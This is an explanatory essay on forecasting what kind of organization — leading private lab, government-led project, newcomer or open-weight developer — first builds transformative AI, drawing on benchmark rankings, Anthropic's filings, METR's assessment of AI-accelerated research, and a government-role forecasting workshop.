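# Forecasting what kind of organization first reaches transformative AI

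## What the question asks and who is at the front now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasts about it concern when it will arrive, but a smaller body of work concerns what kind of organization will build it first. An *attribute forecast* gives the probability that the first developer has a stated property, without predicting which organization it will be. Such forecasts can cover whether the developer will be a private company or a project under government direction, whether it will be one of today's leaders or a firm that nobody has founded yet, and whether it will keep its model to itself or let anyone download it.

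It is often easier to forecast what kind of organization will be first than which one. Suppose three laboratories are so close that each has a one-in-four chance of being first, with the last quarter spread over everyone else. A forecast that names any one organization will probably be wrong, but a forecast that one of today's three leaders will be first has a 75% chance of being right. The kind of organization also tends to matter more than its name to someone drafting a law.

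A public example of this question is *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus. In July 2025 the site's forecasters gave a 76% chance to a for-profit company and 15% to a government. Nonprofits, universities and the open-source community each got 5% or less.

### What counts as getting there

In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a broader term than "artificial general intelligence". That breadth caused confusion, and Muehlhauser reported three years later, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative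 Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly objects that even if AI outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change "comparable" to the industrial revolution.

That is a problem for forecasting, because someone has to be able to judge afterwards whether transformative AI was reached and who reached it. So forecasters usually replace the broad idea with a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability that a system either reaches or does not.

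Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known candidate for transformative AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also list several competing definitions, and forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

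*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, sets out a much narrower threshold called AIR-10, which they used in a forecasting workshop. A system meets it by making leading research teams that work on algorithms and new model architectures progress ten times as fast. Teams that engineer large training runs or design chips don't count. In principle, an experiment could test this. Some teams would work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges would grade the results without knowing which were which. That experiment may never happen, in which case a panel of experts would decide. Even so, AIR-10 is much less vague than "comparable to the industrial revolution".

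The choice of threshold can change the answer to the attribute question as well as the date. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people put it to wide use; and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. Suppose an American company builds a system in 2028 that speeds up its own research tenfold and keeps it in-house. Eighteen months later, a Chinese developer publishes a slightly weaker system for anyone to download. Firms on several continents run it cheaply, and by 2032 economists can see the effect in the growth figures. Under the tenfold test, the first developer is American and closed, but someone who asks whose AI transformed the economy could fairly name the Chinese developer.

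A split like that requires a long gap between invention and wide use. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that the productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after adoption. But they also point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that a capable enough system might speed up its own deployment. If the American company in the example used its head start to deploy first as well, the same developer would be first by both tests. Still, the strongest models and the most widespread ones already differ. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites figures showing that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, at a time when American models led on ability.

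The Metaculus forecasts also vary with the threshold. Forecasters there give a 90% chance that a for-profit developer will build the first AGI, compared with 76% for the first transformative AI. Part of that difference may be due to the format, since the AGI forecasts come from separate yes-or-no questions.

Any threshold that a company can cross in private has a weakness, because the first developer to reach it may not be the first to show publicly that it has done so.

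### Four attributes and their hard cases

Four properties of the first developer matter most: whether it is an incumbent or a newcomer, whether it is private or state-led, whether it is open or closed, and which country it belongs to. Each has unclear cases, and a forecaster needs to decide in advance how to classify them.

A *frontier developer* is an organization whose best model is among the few most capable in the world at the time. An *incumbent* is an organization that is a frontier developer on the day of the forecast, and everyone else is a *newcomer*, regardless of wealth or age. Amazon would probably count as a newcomer, because it has no model in the top few in late 2026. Laboratories inside larger firms are harder to classify. Google DeepMind does Google's frontier research on computers that Google pays for, so it makes little sense to treat the two as separate competitors. But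 if a large firm bought a small laboratory a month before the breakthrough, the answer would depend on whether the buyer's status or the laboratory's counts.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney use a strict rule to separate private projects from state-led ones. They count a project as *government-led* only if a government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished system. If the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and has the power to halt it, but never does, and the company then deploys the model on its own, the project is private because the government acquired nothing. A project is also private if the law requires the company to hand over a copy of any model with military uses but the government has no say over the training.

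A project run by a company under government contract may or may not be government-led. It is government-led if the contract gives officials both the authority to start and stop training and a copy of the model to use as they see fit, even if company staff do all the work and the company keeps a copy. It is not government-led if an agency only buys the model after the company has finished it. This demanding standard will produce lower probabilities for state leadership than a looser phrase like "government involvement" would.

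This rule counts a company controlled by a nonprofit, such as OpenAI, as private. Such a company is hard to classify only when a question divides private developers further. On Metaculus, the AGI forecasts for a for-profit corporation, a government project and a nonprofit were 90%, 11% and 8%, which add up to 109%. The total may exceed 100% because the categories overlap. OpenAI could qualify as both for-profit and nonprofit, and a contractor as both for-profit and governmental. Or perhaps nobody had to make the three answers add up to 100%.

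Models can be more or less open. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The standard definition of open-source AI requires more, including a description of the training data that none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with. A model's weights may also come out after the model is already in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was in use when the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a ranking on October 27, but its weights came out only on November 4. On December 4 another Chinese company, MiniMax, launched its M4 model and promised the weights without giving a date, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek公开AI风险管理政策；MiniMax M4 上线，面向长时间编程和智能体任务* (2026). If either model had been the first to cross some threshold, it would have been a closed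 model at the time, with its weights promised but not yet released.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney treat a system as American if the main decision-makers are American people or companies, or if an American entity owns the resulting intellectual property. The location of the machines is a poor guide to a system's country, since a company can train a model in data centers abroad.

### Reference classes and base rates

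There are no past cases of transformative AI to count, so forecasters use a *reference class*, a set of other past cases they judge similar enough to learn from. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. For example, if governments led four out of ten comparable inventions, the base rate for government leadership is 40%.

It is hard to choose which class of past innovations to take a base rate from. Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted 35 American innovations into five classes and applied their strict rule to each. The government had led 23% of the past AI developments but 78% of the megaprojects, meaning projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP. Transformative AI could belong to both classes. Each class also has so few cases that changing whether a single invention counts as government-led can shift a rate by around ten points. A base rate is therefore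 a starting point, and a forecaster who quotes only one has largely determined the conclusion by choosing it.

### The line-up in December 2026

Three American companies have the strongest public models: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. On November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine tests, and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. The order changes quickly. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best entry had 50 points.

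The leader varies with the measure used. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared the models that came just before these using the index of the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and in mathematics, while the Claude model led in software engineering. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Google had the top three places in the week to November 22, Meta was fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Votes measure what people like, so the coding and science tests seem a better guide for a threshold about speeding up research. Naming the leader requires choosing a measure, but on all of them the leader is nearly the same kind of organization, a large, private American company with closed models.

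These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, and even an announced model can be unavailable. Claude Fable 5 was the top model on the index in June 2026, but it was unavailable when Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results.

Chinese developers lead among open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a public closed model first matched each open model's score. The best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the true gaps could be longer, because the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

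Other open-weight models score well below Kimi. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 points on Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison page for open-weight models. The Chinese companies Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai had 35, 33 and 32, and the American company Thinking Machines had 31. The gap between Kimi and the best closed models also depends on the tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of them in October, Kimi went from 3 points behind the best closed model to 12 overnight, though neither model had changed.

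No government-led project is near the top. The closest thing to one on the open-weight list is the Institute of Foundation Models, which belongs to a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi. Its model scored 18.

### Four rival answers

Given who is at the front now, the obvious answer seems to be that one of today's leading private laboratories gets there first, because it has the money, the chips and the best AI tools for building the next model. A second answer is a government-led project, on the view that a state that comes to see the technology as decisive for its security will not leave it to companies. A third is a newcomer, on the view that today's methods will stall and that the leaders have no special advantage in whatever replaces them. The fourth is a developer of open-weight models, which is already close behind and can draw on resources it does not own. *China’s open AI strategy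 is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes the appeal of this approach for Moonshot, whose own computers had been overwhelmed by demand for its Kimi K3 model. Publishing the weights would let other organizations run the model on their computers.

These answers can overlap, since a newcomer might publish its weights and a government might take over an incumbent. But people who favor different answers mostly disagree about four things.

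One open question is whether leads compound. If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it, which favors the incumbents. If knowledge leaks out as fast as the incumbents produce it, the lead stays small and the leader can change at any time. Another question is whether transformative AI needs a new idea. If more computing power and steady refinement of present methods are enough, a newcomer has little to offer that the incumbents lack.

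The case for a government-led project depends on whether a state would take charge before a company crossed the threshold. A government might be willing to do so but act too late to count under the strict rule. The open-weight case depends on whether a developer that follows the leader can overtake it. A developer that stays three months behind might need only one good idea to move ahead. Or it might keep up only because it can copy the leader, in which case it would stay close for years without ever being first.

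## The case for today's leading private laboratories

The best argument that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google will reach transformative AI first is that being ahead now helps them stay ahead. A company with a strong model sells access to it and spends the income, together with investors' money, on computing power to train a better one. The better model attracts more customers and helps the company's researchers develop the next model sooner. A rival with a weaker model has less income, less computing power and worse research tools. If every step works, the leaders increase their lead over everyone else without needing government funding.

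### Money and computing power

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest public view of the first steps. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document American companies publish before they sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025, and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. For each dollar that Anthropic earned in early 2025, it paid $2.51 for computing power and infrastructure. A year later, in the second quarter of 2026, it paid only 48 cents and made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the filing covers.

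When compute cost more than the laboratories earned, investors had to cover the difference, and they could have stopped. Customers now pay enough to cover the compute bill, with about half of each dollar of revenue left over.

Anthropic had also raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It has since gone public. It has committed about $800 billion to future compute, including about $161 billion for five-year leases on Google's AI chips, through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion for Google's cloud business. More than a third of the total therefore depends on a competitor's technology. This is a serious risk to a forecast that Anthropic in particular will be first, but it matters much less to a forecast of the kind of organization, because an incumbent private company would be using those machines either way.

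Accounts this detailed are not available for most rivals, and OpenAI will probably not list its shares until 2027. But the gap between the leaders and a start-up is clearly large. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day, so it now earns its 2023 revenue in under six hours. Open-weight developers such as Moonshot are also short of computing hardware. The outsiders that could match this spending are other very large companies such as Amazon, but Amazon's open-weight model is six months behind, which suggests that money is not enough.

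Some evidence also supports the next step, that better models bring in more revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the 2026 data then available. Growth sped up because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, came to make up a larger share of the total.

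Anthropic's growth has slowed since then. Its revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, a rate of 4.4-fold a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. So customers do seem to follow quality, and they can leave a company whose models fall behind. Anthropic's $800 billion in commitments, which are supposed to keep it ahead, equal about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and they could ruin the company if growth stopped.

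### AI that speeds up AI research

Another rich company could copy the earlier steps by spending enough. The last step, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is harder to copy because it requires already having the best model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making this step the core of the company's business plan.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of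 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

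Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knows things that its rivals don't and that would help them.

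Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution to the research must be a plausible cause. The company approached the announcement slowly:

- In August it told the public that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. In a private version of the same report it allowed that the true figure might exceed two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.
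- In early November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
- On November 10, in an amended S-1, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

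The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. It is also a much lower bar than the tenfold AIR-10 threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why doubling the rate of progress would require much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Model ability grows with training compute and with the efficiency of the methods that use it. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Finding better methods takes labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labor, so a laboratory would need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labor to go two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research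 goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

These numbers measure labor, while AIR-10 tests progress on algorithms, so they can make AIR-10 seem closer than it is. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor of two or three.

METR's result may also have a less dramatic explanation. In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have gotten the same one-time benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Such a benefit wouldn't compound, and newcomers could get it too by adopting the technique. The public evidence doesn't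 rule out this explanation, though METR's redacted evidence may.

### The evidence from OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By OpenAI's own measurements, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for each workday of human labor by mid-August. People still chose the research priorities and had to step in on over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

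The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main ones:

| What OpenAI measured | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Unaided success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

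Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain all of the rise. The figures also rely on OpenAI's own estimates of the agents' success and of how long the tasks would take a person.

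One result suggests a smaller benefit than Cotra's. When OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that a team with agents is worth about as much as a team 1.7 times its size without them. That is a big effect, but it's hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in labor unless Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI or people are bad at answering such questions.

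A start-up would also have to pay for the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A start-up with 100 researchers could match the median for about $60 million a year, which a well-funded one can afford. Matching the 90th percentile for all 100 would cost over half a billion dollars a year. The start-up would also have to use the models on sale, while the leading laboratories can use their unreleased ones.

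OpenAI also contributed a record of its models' *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, taken before the training that makes it a useful assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

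gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to ordinary human research rather than to AI improving itself, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then used two years of research at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart.

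Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4 and stressed that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The sudden break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader capability indices. METR has suggested that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is much better evidence, despite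 the redactions.

### A worked example of a compounding lead

Suppose a leader is three months ahead, meaning its rivals will need three months to get to where it is today. If everyone moves at the same speed, the lead will stay at three months.

Now suppose the leader moves at twice its rivals' speed for a year. The rivals make 12 months of progress and the leader makes 24, so the lead grows from 3 months to 3 + 24 − 12 = 15 months, measured at the rivals' speed. In general, if the leader is *s* times as fast as its rivals for *t* months, the lead grows by (*s* − 1) × *t* months.

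The example depends on the leader being faster than its rivals, but METR compared Anthropic only with its own past. If OpenAI has also doubled its speed, neither company gains on the other.

The result also changes if the speed-up comes from reaching a certain level of ability. Suppose any laboratory doubles its speed once its models are good enough to help with research, and the leader reaches that level three months before its rivals. When the rivals reach it, the leader is ahead by six months of progress at the old speed. Everyone now moves at double speed, so the rivals can cover that gap in three months, and the lead in calendar time has not grown. To turn a small lead into a permanent one, the leader has to keep getting faster as its models improve, or reach some decisive threshold before the others catch up.

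Knowledge also leaks from the leader to its rivals. The table adds this to the first example by assuming, for simplicity, that rivals recover a tenth of the gap each month.

| Leader's speed relative to rivals | Lead after a year with no leaks | Lead after a year if rivals recover a tenth of the gap each month |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 months | 0.8 months |
| 1.3 times | 6.6 months | 3 months |
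| 2 times | 15 months | 8 months |
| 3 times | 27 months | 15.2 months |

A leader moving 1.3 times as fast as its rivals only holds its position. A leader moving twice as fast would hold its position if the rivals closed a third of the gap every month.

Moonshot's distance from the closed models gives a rough check on which row is closest to reality. By Raschka's measure, its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind them in early December. If Anthropic works at twice Moonshot's speed, those 93 days equal about six months of Moonshot's progress. But if Anthropic had kept up that speed since October 2025 and nothing had leaked, the gap should be more than a year of Moonshot's progress. So Moonshot has probably sped up too or learned a good deal from the leaders, unless the real gap is larger than the public one, as Raschka warns.

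### How the lead could shrink

Different kinds of leaks help different rivals. Published work helps everyone, but the leaders now choose carefully what to publish. When OpenAI released its loss data, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A rival that knows a large improvement is possible has reason to look for it, even without the method. Researchers who change jobs bring more, because they know which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which expensive ones failed. But they can't bring their old employer's compute or unreleased models.

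Anyone who stole a model's weights would get a research assistant as well as a product, but they would still need enough machines to run thousands of copies. A large company or a state would therefore benefit most.

Training on a rival's outputs is harder to prevent. A competitor can pay for access to a model and train its own model to imitate the answers. The leader could stop this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for more compute. A laboratory that finds its model more valuable for research than as a product might accept that loss, and its lead would then be much harder to see from outside.

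Diminishing returns could also limit how much AI speeds up AI research. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. OpenAI expects compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. For example, if AI makes 80% of a team's work ten times as fast and can't help with the rest, a project that used to take 100 days takes 28, including 20 for the part AI can't do. The team is about 3.6 times as fast, and no further improvement in the automated part could make it more than five times as fast.

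Judgment may be the hardest part of research to automate. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which is difficult when the task is choosing a research direction. If progress on judgment stalls, the leading laboratories will stall first, and everyone else will have time to catch up. A shortage of compute would instead favor the leaders, since they have the most of it.

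The loop may also start at several laboratories at once, and the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it already has. That would weaken a forecast that Anthropic will be first, but it would do little to weaken the case for the incumbents as a group, which depends only on their pulling away from everyone else. The gap between the third laboratory and the best outsider therefore matters more here than the gap between the top three. If outsiders speed up as much as the leaders do, or if the leaders agree to slow down and the outsiders don't, the incumbents' remaining advantage will be their money and computing hardware.

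## The case for a government-led project

A large state could match the leading laboratories' money and computing hardware, or take charge of a laboratory that already has both. People who expect a government-led project think a state will do one or the other once its officials see AI as decisive for national security. Whether such a project would come first depends heavily on timing, because the strict rule requires a government to control the training as well as acquire the finished system.

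### Three predictions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI laboratory employee, made the most forceful version of the argument in 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. Then something would frighten officials in Washington, perhaps a model that helped novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories. Around 2026 or 2027 they would start asking whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Soon after, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

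Aschenbrenner's main reason was security. He argued that no private company could keep a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing its model, so the laboratories would need vetting, monitoring and physical protection that only a government can provide. He also thought that officials would refuse to leave such a powerful weapon under a chief executive's command. Finally, he expected competing companies to rush, while a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run for three months to check that the last model was safe.

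These are good reasons for a government to want control, but they don't show that it would act in time. Aschenbrenner himself expected officials to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and his two precedents differ greatly in speed. In 2020 Congress went from ignoring Covid to approving trillions of dollars within weeks. But more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter to the president and the full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb.

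His project might not count as government-led under the strict rule, depending on the terms of the contract. He did not expect the military to employ the researchers, though he allowed that it might. He had in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government.

The second prediction comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, the US government has entered a close partnership with the leading American developer by 2027 and controls key decisions about training and deployment. That is closer to the strict rule, but the company gets most of the way to transformative AI by itself. On its *About Us* page, the project calls major government intervention unlikely before somebody builds an automated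 research engineer. The team also runs the scenario as a tabletop exercise, which starts in April 2027, after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. In some runs, the governments never recognize what is happening, and the leading company ends up with the power. If an automated research engineer already speeds up research tenfold, a government that intervenes only after one is built has missed the AIR-10 threshold.

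The third is a recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a program to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the Commission as calling the program "Manhattan Project-like". *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) reports that the Commission wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating, DX. A commissioner told Axios (2025) that the project would work through contracts with AI companies, so under this plan too, private laboratories would build the AGI.

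As of December 2026, the early steps of Aschenbrenner's sequence have happened roughly as he described. Anthropic's revenue alone is running at about $67 billion a year, and senior officials now treat frontier models as a matter of national security. The later steps have not happened in public. The leading laboratories still compete, and Anthropic has just sold shares to the public. His deadline and the *AI 2027* date are still ahead, so neither prediction has failed. The Commission's proposal has fared worse, because two years after it appeared, the administration relies on voluntary agreements with frontier developers.

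### The forecasting workshop

All three predictions come from people arguing for a view, and none gave a probability. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to estimate a probability more carefully. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports their three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

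The workshop asked participants to assume that an American developer builds the first AIR-10 system, one that speeds up AI research tenfold, by the end of 2035. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. Their forecast therefore does not cover how likely AIR-10 is by 2035 or what happens if China builds it first.

The method, called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), lets people learn from each other without forcing them to agree:

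1. Participants practiced giving probabilities and went through the definitions.
2. Each made a private forecast with written reasons.
3. They saw everyone else's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, and then the data on past technologies.
4. They discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and made final forecasts.

Each participant also gave a 90% interval around their probability. The organizers asked them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give the range they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's probability. Anderson-Samways and Delaney then averaged the participants' answers.

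The average forecast was 34%, with an interval of 11% to 61%. The six forecasters averaged 28% and the five policy experts 40%, so the overall average depends partly on how many of each group accepted the invitation. Even the forecasters' average is well above the 10% on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) in February 2025, even though that question only requires the group to be "part of a government project".

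The participants also divided their forecast among five forms that a government-led project could take.

| Form | How it would work | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | Officials coordinate two or more laboratories, public or private, in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company voluntarily signs a contract and does the work in its own laboratory | 9% |
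| Government laboratory | One laboratory that the government owns or runs does the work from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

The consortium and the contractor make up 23 of the 34 points. Four participants favored a consortium because the government would not want to "pick a winner" among several strong companies. One added that a consortium might need little public money, since officials would mainly coordinate laboratories that already have funding. But companies that have competed for years may work together badly, and a consortium takes time to set up.

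A contract with one company is simpler. The company would get funding and perhaps some legal protection, and it might sign because it feared something worse later if it refused. A contract can therefore be hard to distinguish from compulsion. The workshop counted a project as a contract if the company accepted the original deal willingly, even under pressure, and as compulsion only if officials used a legal instrument to impose it. The most likely instrument is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the government used during the Covid pandemic.

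Four participants doubted that a government laboratory could catch up, since such laboratories were far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent. Nationalization was also unlikely. A takeover would count only if it came in the middle of the project, before anybody had seen the result, and two participants thought officials would be more likely to seize a company after a training run had produced something impressive. Staff might also resign in protest, and much of a laboratory's value would leave with them.

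Participants gave a 46% chance that, if a government-led project succeeded, the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it. The experts gave 53% and the forecasters 40%. National security would be the main reason for the project, and the Pentagon has a larger budget and more experience with advanced research than the Energy Department. But the Energy Department has more supercomputers and long experience running national laboratories with private partners. Military control might also exclude foreign researchers, on whom the leading AI laboratories depend. In the historical cases, the share under military or intelligence control averaged 77%, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney calculated this only after the workshop, so the participants never saw it.

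### The record of past technologies

Before making their final forecasts, the participants saw the base rates from the 35 past American innovations. Advanced AI seems to share a feature with each of the five reference classes.

| Reference class | Shared feature | Share that was government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many industries end up using them | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | A serious field is trying to build something very difficult | 63% |
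| Dual-use technologies | They have both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | They cost more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Past AI developments | They come from the same field | 23% |

The participants could also use an interactive tool to choose their own weights for the classes. With equal weights, it gave a 59% probability of a government-led project, with an interval of 21% to 88%. The tool's figure is higher than the plain average of the five shares, which is 52%, because the tool estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership and then predicts the result for a technology that has all five features.

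Consortia and private contracts were the most common forms in this record, and nationalization never occurred. This fits the participants' ranking of the five forms.

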